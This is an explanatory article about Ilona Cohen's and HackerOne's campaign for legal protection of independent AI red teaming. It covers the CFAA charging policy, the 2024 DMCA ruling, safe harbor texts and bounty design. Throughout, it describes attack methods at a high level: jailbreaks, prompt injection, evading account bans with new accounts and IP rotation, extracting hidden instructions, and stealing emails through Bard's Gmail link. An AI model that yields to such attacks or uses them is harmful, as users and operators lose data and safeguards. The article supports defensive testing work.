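# Ilona Cohen on AI bug bounties and vulnerability disclosure for AI

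## Cohen's proposal and the legal risk it addresses

Ilona Cohen argues that people outside an AI company should be able to test its systems for harmful behavior as well as security holes without fearing a lawsuit or a criminal charge. Many software companies already publish rules for reporting flaws in their products, promise not to sue outsiders who follow the rules, and often pay for the reports. Cohen wants the same arrangement for AI, including for tests that the usual security rules leave out, such as whether a model discriminates or produces toxic text.

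Cohen is chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, a San Francisco company that runs such programs for clients including General Motors, Goldman Sachs and the US Department of Defense. HackerOne (2022) announced her appointment in July 2022, and the company's current biography of her, *Ilona Cohen*, lists the same post. She came from Aledade, a venture-backed technology company, and before that had worked in the Obama White House, first as a senior lawyer to the president and then as General Counsel of the Office of Management and Budget. She also belonged to the White House group whose work on cybersecurity strategy led to Hack the Pentagon, the US government's first bug bounty, which HackerOne ran. HackerOne has a commercial interest in her argument, because it sells AI red teaming (deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave to find its flaws), and wider legal protection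 for testers would probably expand that market.

### How a disclosure program works

A vulnerability disclosure program is a published channel for outsiders to report flaws to an organization, usually without pay. The organization posts a policy that lists the systems open to testing, the methods it forbids and the address for reports. A researcher who finds a flaw writes up the steps that reproduce it. The organization's staff or a contractor such as HackerOne repeats those steps, discards duplicate and mistaken reports, and rates the flaw's severity. Engineers then fix it, and the researcher normally waits for the fix before publishing.

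An organization with a bug bounty program also pays for valid reports, usually more for severe flaws, which attracts people who would not do the work unpaid. Sometimes a middleman pays instead. The Zero Day Initiative, which began in 2005 and now belongs to the security firm Trend Micro, buys findings from independent researchers and passes them to the vendor, which normally has 120 days to fix the flaw before the Initiative publishes it. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the advocacy group disclose.io, describes how one flaw in Microsoft's Exchange mail server went through this process. A contestant demonstrated the flaw at the Initiative's hacking contest in Berlin in May 2026, and Microsoft shipped a fix in August.

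The posted policy also affects whether testing is legal, because liability under American computer crime law depends on whether the owner authorized the access. An owner who invites testing has authorized it, within the limits the invitation sets. A researcher with no invitation relies on the goodwill of the company and prosecutors. Cohen's argument about AI starts with this risk, because both the invitations and the official assurances mostly concern security.

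### The gap in the charging policy

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986 to prosecute computer crime, as McLaughlin recounted for NPR in *Justice Department is being urged to protect researchers testing AI platforms* (2024). It punishes people who enter a computer without authorization or go beyond the authorization they have, and it has no exception for people who do so to help. In May 2022 the Department of Justice adopted a policy that works much like an exception, telling federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge people for good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", must design the work to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to make that kind of device or service safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then extorts the owner does not qualify,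 even if they call it research. Prosecutors must also consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge.

Cohen's complaint is about the words "security flaw or vulnerability". Suppose a researcher checks whether a company's hiring model ranks women below equally qualified men. Such a ranking would be unfair, but it would not leak data or let an intruder in. On a plain reading, the researcher is not looking for a security flaw, so the department's promise does not cover the work.

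Cohen raised this with the department on April 16, 2024, in HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024). She wrote that the 2022 policy left "a potential gap" for people who test AI for bias, discrimination, toxic content, misinformation and other harms outside security. She asked the department to extend the policy to good-faith red teaming for those harms, while still excluding extortion and the removal of large volumes of data. She also wanted officials, companies and civil society to agree on common expectations for independent testers, including how they should disclose what she called algorithmic flaws. Her last request was to adapt the legal frameworks for sharing cybersecurity information so that organizations could also exchange findings about AI trustworthiness.

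The word "potential" is accurate because other parts of the 2022 policy make the gap smaller than it first looks. The department said that breaking an access restriction in a website's terms of service does not by itself justify a federal charge, and neither does creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites. Researchers who audit for discrimination use these methods, so the person testing the hiring model already has some protection. A tester is still exposed if, for example, they open a new account after the company has closed the old one, or enter part of a system they know is off limits. The policy also binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still bring civil claims under the CFAA. A later administration can replace the policy, as the 2022 version replaced one from 2014.

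The department's reply was friendly, but it did not grant the main request. In October 2024 Nicole Argentieri, then head of the Criminal Division and one of the people Cohen had written to, spoke at a Washington think tank. In *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*, she called independent AI red teaming essential and said it could protect people against discrimination and bias as well as security failures. She announced that her division was revising its Vulnerability Disclosure Framework, a 2017 guide for organizations that want to set up disclosure programs, to cover AI systems and intellectual property law. She also promised to hear researchers' concerns about how criminal statutes might apply to red teaming. But she announced no change to the charging policy, and the framework does little for someone testing the product of a company that has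 no disclosure program. Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming* raised a related doubt about whether the large AI companies would follow the department's lead. Cohen nonetheless applauded the department's advocacy in an October 7 statement from HackerOne (2024).

A year later, she was less satisfied. On October 27, 2025, she signed HackerOne's *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a filing to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. She wrote that "no action has yet been taken" to extend protection to broader AI research, and asked the office to lead an effort across agencies. She still cited a letter from April 2024 as proof of the Justice Department's support. She did not mention a revised disclosure framework, which suggests the department had not issued one.

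Little has changed since. In January 2026 Cohen said of the 2022 policy that "it doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, and argued that industry would have to do the groundwork itself. That month HackerOne launched its AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise of legal protection that companies can adopt. HackerOne's *Public Policy* lists the company's policy submissions through October 2026 and shows no second request to the Justice Department. The largest recent change in federal hacking policy was a memorandum President Trump signed in August 2026, which allows vetted private firms to conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. As *Policy Pulse* pointed out, the memorandum did not amend the CFAA, and good-faith researchers still depend on that 1986 statute and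 prosecutors' discretion.

### The copyright ruling of 2024

Cohen has also tried to remove a risk created by copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The statute defines circumvention broadly, to include avoiding, bypassing, deactivating or impairing a measure without the copyright owner's authority. Every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, the Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions where the ban interferes with lawful uses. Security researchers won an exemption in 2015.

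In the round that ended in 2024, HackerOne, a group of academics and an advocacy group called the Hacking Policy Council backed a new exemption for research into bias and other harmful outputs of AI systems. The council's coordinator, Harley Geiger, described a typical case at a hearing on April 17, 2024 (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Public Hearing*, 2024). A researcher studies discrimination in an AI system through an ordinary account, and the operator finds out and suspends the account. The terms allow only one account per user, but the researcher opens another with a new email address, and perhaps a new credit card and a tool that rotates IP addresses. Geiger thought the researcher had then circumvented an access control. He thought a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block, could also count if it exposed protected information about the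 system.

Lawyers for the entertainment industry doubted that getting past a model's guardrails was circumvention. David Taylor, who represented the licensing body for DVD copy protection, compared jailbreaks to video game cheats, which change how a program behaves without unlocking access to it. Steven Englund, speaking for film, music, news and video game associations, said that the real obstacle was contract law and that the Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations". To win the exemption, the proponents had to argue that their own everyday methods might be illegal. Geiger saw that the opposite finding would also help them, and told the officials that if these methods were not circumvention, it would be excellent to have that in writing.

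He got much of what he asked for. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption because it would not remove the obstacles researchers described, which came from companies' control over their own online platforms. She also thought it unlikely that the research methods fell under Section 1201. She considered the research valuable and probably noninfringing, and suggested that Congress might want to act. The Librarian adopted her recommendation in full, according to the Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024), and the rule took effect on October 28, 2024.

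Other parts of the government had wanted a different result. The Justice Department's computer crime section had written in April that good-faith research on harmful AI outputs should be exempt, and Senator Mark Warner had urged the Copyright Office to consider covering safety flaws such as bias. The NTIA, the telecommunications agency that the Office must consult, also supported protection for AI trustworthiness research. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the Office's general counsel said the two agencies disagreed because the NTIA tends to look at policy, while the Office has to consider what Section 1201 authorizes it to do.

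In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, Cohen regretted the refusal but welcomed part of the reasoning, which she read as clearly stating that several common methods do not violate Section 1201. Her list includes opening a new account after a ban, jailbreak prompts, techniques involving rate limits, and prompt injection, which is text or other input that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. Casey Ellis, founder of the bounty company Bugcrowd, took much the same view in Security Magazine. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* was more cautious. It concluded that researchers who use only these techniques "may not be liable" under Section 1201, but that breaking encryption probably remains illegal and the CFAA can still apply.

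The guarded reading is safer because Perlmutter's overall finding was only that the methods were "unlikely" to fall under the section, and a court could still disagree with her. A researcher who receives a threatening letter would have a good argument in reply, but not an exemption.

Perlmutter invited researchers to return if they could show that Section 1201 itself was hindering their work, and the current three-year cycle is their first chance to do so. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives supporters of new exemptions until December 7, 2026 to file their first evidence. The existing exemption for security research seems likely to be renewed. *Policy Pulse* counted four petitions to renew it, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one, for repairing medical devices.

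### Whether legal fear deters research

Cohen maintains that unclear law has a chilling effect on independent testing, but, as she accurately reports, the Copyright Office's ruling found too little evidence that Section 1201 significantly deterred researchers. The Office did recognize that researchers faced difficulties, which it traced to the companies that run the platforms.

Most of the testimony fits that diagnosis. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, told the hearing that his lab had considered evaluating one developer's systems, read the terms of service and emailed the company, but never got an answer, which left the researchers worried about liability. Co-authors of his who were red teaming the image generator Midjourney lost their accounts and money they had put into them. Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) describes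 a harsher case. After a researcher reported that an image model readily produced copyrighted pictures, the model's owner banned the researcher's account and the ones that followed. It also rewrote its terms to tell anyone who knowingly infringed at its expense that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The same letter quotes a paper on automated jailbreaking by researchers who kept an experiment small because of rate limits and the risk of suspension.

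These reports describe fear of legal action alongside the more ordinary fear of losing a user account, and the companies are the source of both. The letter cites no case of an AI tester being prosecuted or sued, but argues that the Office had never required litigation as proof when it considered related exemptions. That is a fair point, although it leaves the size of the effect unknown.

Supporters of the exemption relied heavily on an open letter of March 2024 in which more than 350 researchers and advocates called for protection. Englund searched it for any reference to circumvention or Section 1201 and found only complaints about terms of service. Longpre replied that a letter written for a whole community would not cite statutes, and that this one did mention legal reprisal. The letter is decent evidence that many researchers are worried, but it does little to establish which law worries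 them and cannot show how many studies they dropped.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) has firmer evidence about the companies themselves, though two of its authors, Longpre and Kevin Klyman, argued for the exemption. It reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none gave outside testers comprehensive protection. It also found that researchers could either wait for approval from access programs that did not respond or break the rules and risk their accounts. The review dates from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the rules may have changed since, but some limits remained in January 2026. CyberScoop reported that month that OpenAI chose its outside red teamers through an application process and that Anthropic defined good-faith security research as testing solely to identify a reportable vulnerability.

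This evidence supports Cohen's claim that a deterrent exists, but it also shows that her requests to the government could do little about it. Even if the Justice Department granted all of them, a company could still close a tester's account. Only the companies can promise not to, so HackerOne's turn toward industry in 2026 looks like more than a second-best option.

At the hearing, Cohen described a problem that bans do not explain. HackerOne's testers have permission from the customer that hired them. While testing that customer's software, they may find a flaw in the underlying large language model, which belongs to another company that has given them no permission. Cohen said there had been "some concern" about whether to report such flaws. She gave no figures or examples, so it is hard to know how often this happens. When it does, the testers have already found the flaw, but the legal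 uncertainty discourages them from telling the one company that could fix the model for everyone who uses it.

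## What the two safe harbor statements promise

HackerOne addresses this uncertainty with a standard text that a company adds to its disclosure program, so that researchers know in advance how the company will treat them. HackerOne has offered one text for security research since 2022 and another for AI research since January 2026. Cohen told CyberScoop that industry's work on AI testing should follow the example of the earlier campaign to convince the Justice Department that security researchers were an asset, which succeeded. She also saw a risk in waiting, because companies were deploying AI faster than legal frameworks could adapt.

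### The Gold Standard Safe Harbor

HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* defines good-faith security research in nearly the same words as the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, including the word "solely" and the restriction to security flaws and vulnerabilities. The overlap helps researchers, since work that meets HackerOne's definition probably meets the prosecutors' definition too, but it also means the statement has the same gap Cohen complains about.

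The adopting company then declares such research to be "authorized activity". This clause probably matters most under the CFAA, because a company that has published the statement would struggle to argue in court that it never gave permission. The company also waives any part of its terms of service or acceptable use policy that conflicts with good-faith research. Without that waiver, a researcher with permission to test a product could still breach a contract that forbids, say, automated requests.

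The company also promises not to sue researchers or report them, even if they bypass technical protections on in-scope applications. This covers Section 1201 claims by the company itself. If someone else takes legal action, the company will "take steps to make known" that the research was in good faith. It doesn't offer to pay for a lawyer, though a letter from the system's owner could still persuade a prosecutor to drop the matter.

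While the program is active, these promises cover researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow its guidelines. They do not cover third-party infrastructure, such as a cloud host's servers, because the company cannot authorize tests on systems it does not own.

### What changes for AI

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* keeps this structure but changes much of the wording.

| | Gold Standard Safe Harbor | AI Research Safe Harbor |
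|---|---|---|
| What the tester looks for | "a security flaw or vulnerability" | "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" |
| Purpose of access | "solely" good-faith testing, investigation or correction | The same plus evaluation, without "solely" |
| Whose safety the results must serve | That class of products or services, or their users | That AI system, or its users |
| Conflicting terms of service | Company waives them | Company lifts them "on a limited basis" |
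| Main condition | Good-faith effort to follow guidelines while the program is active | Report to the company while the program is active |
| Help if someone else sues | Company makes the good faith known | The same, if the researcher asks and the company has the information |
| Examples of bad faith | None in the text | Demanding payment for findings, needless damage or data theft, copying the system to compete |

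The phrase "unintended outcome" gives researchers what Cohen had asked the Justice Department for. Someone who tests a model for bias or toxic text no longer has to present the result as a security problem. Rob Enderle, an industry analyst quoted in MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*, said older frameworks assume that "a bug is a bug", while an AI vulnerability might be an unintended bias or a way around a safety feature. But the word "unintended" could cause trouble if, for example, a lender deliberately built a model to charge some neighborhoods more, because a researcher would have to argue that the result was still a "flaw".

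Dropping "solely" helps people with mixed motives. An academic usually wants a publication as well as a safer product, and a hostile lawyer could use that against them under the Gold Standard wording. The AI text still requires researchers to use the results mainly for security or safety, but it is stricter about whose safety counts. A researcher who compares ten hiring models to advise a regulator may help improve hiring software in general without doing much for any one of the ten.

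HackerOne does not define "on a limited basis". The phrase most likely means that the company lifts only the rules that would obstruct the research, and only for that research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) had proposed model wording with a similar limit. AI companies have good reason to want such a limit, because their usage policies ban the outputs a tester tries to produce, and a full waiver would give people who misuse the system an excuse. But a company could also read the phrase as a cap on accounts or requests, and the researcher might learn of that reading only after doing the research.

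The clause on competing products has no counterpart in the Gold Standard. Researchers can study a model by recording its answers to a huge number of questions, but developers can also use those answers to train a rival model. Under the clause, copying a system to compete with it "may be inconsistent" with good faith. This should not worry most testers, but researchers employed by a rival developer may need to show that their employer did not use the results to build its own product.

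The reporting condition is harder to defend. HackerOne advises customers to make protection apply by default, and warns that if protection depends on terms accepted when a report is submitted, earlier work may not be covered. Under the AI text, a researcher who tests in March and plans to report in June similarly cannot be sure of protection in between, and may lose it altogether if the company pauses its program in May. Pauses are common; pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), from the makers of an automated testing tool, found 135 of 590 programs paused. It is also unclear what someone who finds no flaw should report.

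The conflict with the guidance is only partial, because the guidance also assumes that the researcher discloses the work. A company can also reasonably expect to hear about flaws in its own product. But HackerOne could have protected research from the start and required researchers to report flaws promptly.

### An example: the shop's chatbot

Suppose a furniture shop has a chatbot that answers questions and offers payment plans. The shop wrote the chatbot's instructions but rents the language model from an AI company. A researcher suspects that the chatbot treats customers differently based on their names. The shop's terms allow one account per person, but she opens twenty under invented names and sends the same credit request from each. The chatbot offers interest-free credit to customers with typically white names and asks those with typically Black names for a deposit.

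If the shop has adopted only the Gold Standard, she has little protection. She was not looking for a way into the system or for anyone's data, so her work probably isn't security research as the statement defines it. The shop has not waived its one-account rule for her and could sue her for breaching its terms. If she had been trying to make the chatbot reveal other customers' orders, the statement would have protected her.

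Under the AI Research Safe Harbor, the biased offers count as an unintended outcome, assuming the shop did not want them. The shop authorizes the researcher's tests, partly lifts the one-account rule and promises not to sue, provided she reports the problem while the program is active.

Adopting either statement does not change the program's scope, which could still cause a problem. HackerOne's guide for customers, *AI Bug Bounty*, gives "bias without security impact" as an example of something to exclude. If the shop followed that suggestion, she could not expect a reward. The statement also leaves unclear whether the exclusion would affect her legal protection. She should ask the shop before starting, as both texts advise.

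The AI company that made the model has promised the researcher nothing under either statement, because the shop can give up only its own right to sue. The model's maker might decide that her prompts broke its usage policy and threaten her with legal action. The shop would then confirm her good faith if she asked. To learn whether the bias came from the model or from the shop's instructions, she would probably need to test the model directly, under its maker's terms. Cohen described much the same problem at the 2024 copyright hearing. The statement her company published two years later does not solve this problem, which is a serious limit for any business that rents its model.

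### Adoption

The Gold Standard is now on by default for every new HackerOne program, and a customer that doesn't want it must contact its account manager. In the 2022 version of its guidance, HackerOne described this only as a longer-term plan. The AI statement applies only if a program's owner selects it. After that, only the account manager can switch it off, which makes it harder for a company to withdraw the promise on impulse during a dispute. A program can adopt either statement or both, and it displays a badge for each. HackerOne tells customers that researchers may favor programs with the badge.

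When it announced the AI statement, HackerOne (2026) called the Gold Standard "widely adopted" but gave no figure. The only outside count is from pwnkit, which found the Gold Standard on 171 of the 590 programs, or 29 percent, in May 2026. That count is rough because pwnkit included only programs visible to a researcher's account and did not publish its data. The other 71 percent may still protect researchers, since companies can write their own terms. IBM (2025), for example, uses almost the same definition of good-faith research but requires testers to avoid harm to IBM as well as to the public.

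There is no public count or list of organizations that have adopted the AI Research Safe Harbor. HackerOne named several customers in its announcement, including Anthropic and General Motors, but did not say that any of them had adopted the new text. Its guidance names four organizations that offer safe harbor, including John Deere and the United States Postal Service, but the 2022 version already named the same four.

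### Accounts, prosecutors and unwilling companies

The simplest objection to Cohen's approach is that a company can decline to take part. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, reported that many corporate legal teams were risk-averse and that several companies would not change their policies until the government made them. They asked Congress to protect AI researchers by law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI developers, gives some support to Cohen's approach. It argues that before any legislation passes, developers can come close to a legal safe harbor through contractual commitments, by publishing testing permissions and promising not to retaliate. That should work for companies that want outside testing, but companies that would rather not hear about their flaws are the least likely to sign, and researchers probably need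 protection from those companies most.

A company's promise also cannot stop a prosecutor. Longpre and colleagues noted that corporate safe harbors cover only civil liability, and that producing certain images can be a crime whatever the company permits. The promise still gives the researcher some protection, because the company agrees not to report them and its authorization would weaken a CFAA charge. But the adopting company limits only its own legal action, so an injured customer could still sue. That is less protection than Enderle suggested when he told MSSP Alert that the framework would shield security firms from much of the liability if something went wrong.

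Neither HackerOne statement mentions accounts. This is the largest omission, since researchers at the copyright hearing complained more about bans than about lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public interest research. A researcher could argue that a company that has lifted a rule should not ban people for breaking it. But an automated filter may not recognize a researcher, and many developers' terms let them close an account without giving a reason.

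For this reason Longpre and colleagues proposed a separate "technical safe harbor". A company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, offer a transparent appeal and reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended. The difficulty is telling researchers from attackers who claim to be researchers. One proposal is for universities or nonprofits to vet people in advance and take responsibility for any misuse traced to their access keys. Meta already uses a similar model to share social media data through the University of Michigan. A company unwilling to let others decide who gets access could keep that control but open its appeals process to outside scrutiny.

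*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that safe harbors cover suspensions as well as lawsuits. HackerOne lists the memo by Klyman and colleagues among the recommendations its AI statement is "aligned" with. That memo opens with the complaint that AI companies implicitly threaten to ban researchers, so the absence of any commitment about accounts is unlikely to be an oversight.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's own terms

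Large AI developers also write their own promises, which can leave them a good deal of control. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues objected that Meta and Anthropic kept "sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which would let a company disqualify research it disliked. HackerOne likewise advises in its guidance that a company should not decide this alone, that the two sides should turn to best practices if they disagree, and that a company should not remove protection retroactively. But HackerOne left these principles out of both standard texts, so a company can adopt either one without accepting them.

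When Anthropic (2026) closed its older disclosure program on HackerOne on May 7, the program used the Gold Standard alongside Anthropic's own policy, which made protection depend on the company's "sole determination" of good faith. A researcher could not easily tell which promise applied. Anthropic directed new reports to its public bug bounty, which kept the "sole determination" wording. The bounty terms recorded that day had no entry for either HackerOne statement, although Anthropic may have added one since.

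Those terms also put jailbreaks and harmful content out of scope, and Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of models. Anthropic invites reports of such problems by email and lists bounties on HackerOne for flaws in its classifiers, the filters that screen for misuse. But its promise not to sue covers research that follows the policy, so someone who emails a jailbreak has no clear assurance of protection. The bounty terms also require researchers to wait for written confirmation from Anthropic before they publish a vulnerability.

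OpenAI has moved closer to what Cohen wants. After reading a draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, it extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though they still found the scope ambiguous. Its red teaming network gives selected outsiders a limited role, and some members work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. In March, however, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety and abuse problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. The bounty excludes general jailbreaks, and OpenAI tests for some harms, such as biological risk, in private campaigns that researchers must apply to join. According to SecurityWeek, the public bounty runs on Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, under the rules of OpenAI's security bounty with some additions.

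OpenAI now rewards researchers who report ways to evade its account suspensions and bans. It does not promise in its announcement that it won't ban those researchers.

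## How bounty programs test AI security and AI safety

Whether a company's legal promise covers a tester can depend on whether the company regards the work as security or safety. HackerOne sells both kinds of test, and its *AI Safety vs. AI Security* separates them by goal. AI security testing is meant to stop attackers from using an AI system to steal or tamper with data or disable the systems around it. AI safety testing is meant to stop the AI from producing harmful content, such as bomb-making instructions or offensive language, even if nobody has broken in.

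A typical security finding is a chatbot that reveals another customer's records, and a typical safety finding is a picture or answer that the company has banned. The company confirms a security flaw by repeating the tester's steps and seeing whether the data comes out. That check is unreliable for harmful content because a generative model can give a different answer each time, so someone has to judge whether the output matches the harm the company described.

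### Bard and Snap

HackerOne's example of a security test involves Google's chatbot Bard. Google had launched a feature that connected Bard to users' Gmail, Drive and Docs. In less than 24 hours, three researchers showed that an attacker could use the connection to steal a victim's emails, which was clearly harmful. Google paid them $20,000.

Before Snap, the company behind Snapchat, launched its first text-to-image product, its safety team picked eight categories of harmful imagery to test for, including violence, sex, self-harm and eating disorders. People disagree about which pictures belong in these categories, so according to HackerOne, Snap wrote more than 100 flags, each a detailed description of a banned image with a price attached. Snap and HackerOne adjusted the prices during the exercise to keep researchers interested, and Snap removed each flag once someone had captured it. A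 second exercise had only ten flags, which were harder and paid more, and only four of the 21 researchers captured any.

Ilana Arbisser, Snap's technical lead for AI safety, was surprised that many of the researchers who got past the filters knew little about AI. That supports Cohen's view that a community of security testers can do this work. But the evidence comes from HackerOne, which sold the service. HackerOne also doesn't say how many of the first 100 flags the researchers captured, so it is hard to judge how well Snap's filters worked.

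### Where bias and jailbreaks belong

Cohen and HackerOne have not always distinguished security from safety in the same way. In February 2024, she wrote on behalf of HackerOne (2024) to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that publishes voluntary technical guidance, and discussed bias under "harms unrelated to security and safety". She recommended a separate process for handling reports of such harms, possibly with different staff, because evaluating them takes different skills.

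HackerOne's customer guides classify bias as a safety issue. *AI Systems Testing* lists biased content under safety, along with toxic and illegal content, and the company's bug bounty guide adds evading safeguards to that category. But in a February 2026 filing to the British government on HackerOne's behalf (HackerOne, 2026), Cohen listed jailbreaks and "safety guardrail bypass" as AI-specific vulnerabilities, along with data poisoning and prompt injection. She listed discrimination and "safety failures" separately, as non-security harms that bounties can also cover.

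Jailbreaks are hard to classify as security or safety problems because the tester deliberately defeats a control, as in a security attack, but usually gets harmful content rather than someone's data. If a company calls a jailbreak a vulnerability, its security team will probably handle the report and pay according to severity, and the tester can argue that the Gold Standard Safe Harbor applies. If the company calls it a safety problem, other staff may judge the output and pay a flat sum, and the tester may need the AI Research Safe Harbor.

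A report sent to the wrong program may earn nothing. When Twitter (2021) ran a contest to find bias in one of its algorithms, it warned that it would close any bias report sent to its security bounty as "Not Applicable". Companies should therefore say in their policies where to send jailbreak and bias reports, since testers can't tell from the words "security" and "safety".

### Setting up a program

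Cohen's 2024 filing draws on HackerOne's playbook to describe how to adapt a bounty program to AI, and HackerOne's current guide adds practical detail. A company running a program first lists every component it wants tested, from the chat window to the services the AI can reach. It also says what the AI must not do. HackerOne gives the example of an assistant that should not access other users' data or change the current user's account. The company should also list what it will not pay for, such as harmless factual errors.

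Safety tests need precise objectives. Cohen warned that if a company asks only for an image of a harmful subject, testers will send images that fit the wording but not the intent. A request for "a violent image" could bring in a cartoon fight, while a request for "a photorealistic image of one person stabbing another" leaves less room for interpretation.

AI testers also need more information than testers get in much security work, where they often start with as little knowledge as an outside attacker. Cohen said AI testers should know a model's purpose, where the company will use it, and its existing safeguards and limits. HackerOne recommends giving them an overview of the system's design, a test copy filled with dummy data, ready-made accounts and generous rate limits. The accounts and rate limits would solve some of the problems that researchers described at the 2024 copyright hearing,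 but only for testers whom the company has admitted to the program.

Cohen asked for a team with varied backgrounds and enough people to collaborate. In *An Emerging Playbook for AI Red Teaming With HackerOne*, Rice, Sherrets and Prins recommend 15 to 25 testers and report that a team of 18 made 26 valid findings in its first 24 hours and more than 100 in two weeks. HackerOne now runs AI red teaming with selected groups of ten to several hundred people, while its AI bug bounties can be open to its whole community, which it says has more than two million members.

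Cohen suggested a program of 15 to 60 days to test a specific aspect of safety, or one with no end date if the system changes quickly. HackerOne's guide advises companies to freeze non-critical updates during the bounty. A company could do that for a month but could hardly do so indefinitely, so testers in an open-ended program will sometimes report flaws in a version the company has already replaced.

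Most of these tests are private because the material is sensitive, but Cohen encouraged companies to publish statistics on the flaws they find and fix so that others can learn from them. Testers may have to look at disturbing material for weeks, so she also recommended admitting only adults who explicitly consent, offering mental health support and encouraging breaks. Before the Snap exercise, organizers surveyed researchers about how much offensive content they could tolerate. HackerOne's platform blurred harmful images until a researcher chose to see them.

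### Paying for flaws and flags

For security flaws, HackerOne recommends paying by severity, with higher minimums if the system is complex or has already been through extensive testing.

| Severity | Example | Usual minimum | Minimum for a harder target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | An attacker uses the assistant to change another user's password | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| High | The assistant reveals hidden instructions or sensitive technical data | $2,000 | $5,000 |
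| Medium | An attacker can call restricted internal functions, but no data or settings change | $750 | $2,000 |
| Low | The assistant leaks non-sensitive details of its instructions | $200 | $500 |

For safety problems, it recommends flags with a fixed price for each severity level, such as $250 for an image containing blood. It recommends this because many different prompts can produce the same harm. If the company treated every prompt as a new flaw, it would have to rate each one separately. If it treated them all as duplicates, it would pay only the first tester and might never hear about the other prompts.

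Suppose a greeting-card company has an AI assistant that manages customers' accounts and draws pictures for their cards. The company pays HackerOne's usual minimums for security flaws and offers $250 for getting the assistant to produce a flag, described as a realistic picture of a bleeding person. It pays only the first person to report a given security flaw, but it pays for each clearly different way of getting the assistant to draw the picture.

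One researcher earns $5,000 for showing that the assistant will change another customer's password, which lets an attacker take over the account. A second researcher reports the same flaw the next day and gets nothing, because the engineers already know what to fix. Three others earn $250 each for producing the banned picture in different ways, which brings the company's total payout to $5,750.

Paying three times for the picture is reasonable because each route gives the engineers another case to test their filter against. But the bill has no natural limit. If testers found 40 routes, the company would owe $10,000 for one kind of picture, twice what it paid for the account takeover.

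Snap kept this cost down by paying the bounty only for the most realistic image when several researchers submitted images for the same flag. It also gave bonuses for any data it fed back into its model. Under that rule, the card company would pay $250 once, plus perhaps two smaller bonuses. However, researchers don't know in advance whether a successful image will earn the full bounty, and judging which image is most realistic is subjective.

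Cohen's filing recommends combining such rewards with a fixed fee for taking part. If Snap's second exercise had offered only rewards, the 17 researchers who captured no flags would have earned nothing, although their failures were useful evidence that the filters worked. Researchers who expect to go unpaid are also likely to stop once the easy flags are gone.

### Twitter's bias contest

Cohen's main precedent for bounties beyond security is Twitter's 2021 contest on the algorithm that chose which part of a photo to show in a preview. HackerOne hosted the contest. Users had complained in October 2020 that the algorithm treated people unequally, and Twitter's own study confirmed the problem, according to a company post that Predictive Analytics World republished in part.

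Twitter's algorithmic bias challenge was open to anyone with a HackerOne account from July 30 to August 6, 2021. Twitter gave entrants the model and its code and asked them to design their own assessment of its harms. Four judges helped score the entries, looking for numerical and qualitative evidence. IAPP's *Twitter launches algorithmic bias detection challenge* reported five prizes, with $3,500 for first place. The prizes totaled $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). That is about a third of what Google paid for the Bard flaw.

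The winner, graduate student Bogdan Kulynych, found that the algorithm favored slim, young faces with light or warm-toned skin. Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people* also describes an entry showing that the algorithm cropped out elderly and disabled people. Another of the top three entries identified a preference for English over Arabic script, according to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*. Twitter presented the results at DEF CON, a hacking conference.

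The contest gives some support to Cohen's 2024 proposal to handle bias separately. One badly cropped photo could be an accident, so an entrant had to show a pattern across many photos, and the judges had to assess the method as well as the result. They could not have done this by repeating an exploit or checking one image against a flag.

The contest is weaker evidence that bias bounties work for commercial AI in general. Entrants had the code, which outsiders rarely get for a commercial chatbot. Twitter had also begun showing uncropped photos on its mobile timeline that May, so the findings probably had little effect on the product. Cohen's description of what the entrants found has become vaguer. In 2024 she wrote that the contest had uncovered unfairness, discrimination and bias in Twitter's algorithms, but in the HackerOne filing of February 2026 this became "validated unintended outcomes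 from social media algorithms". The newer phrase matches her company's AI Research Safe Harbor.

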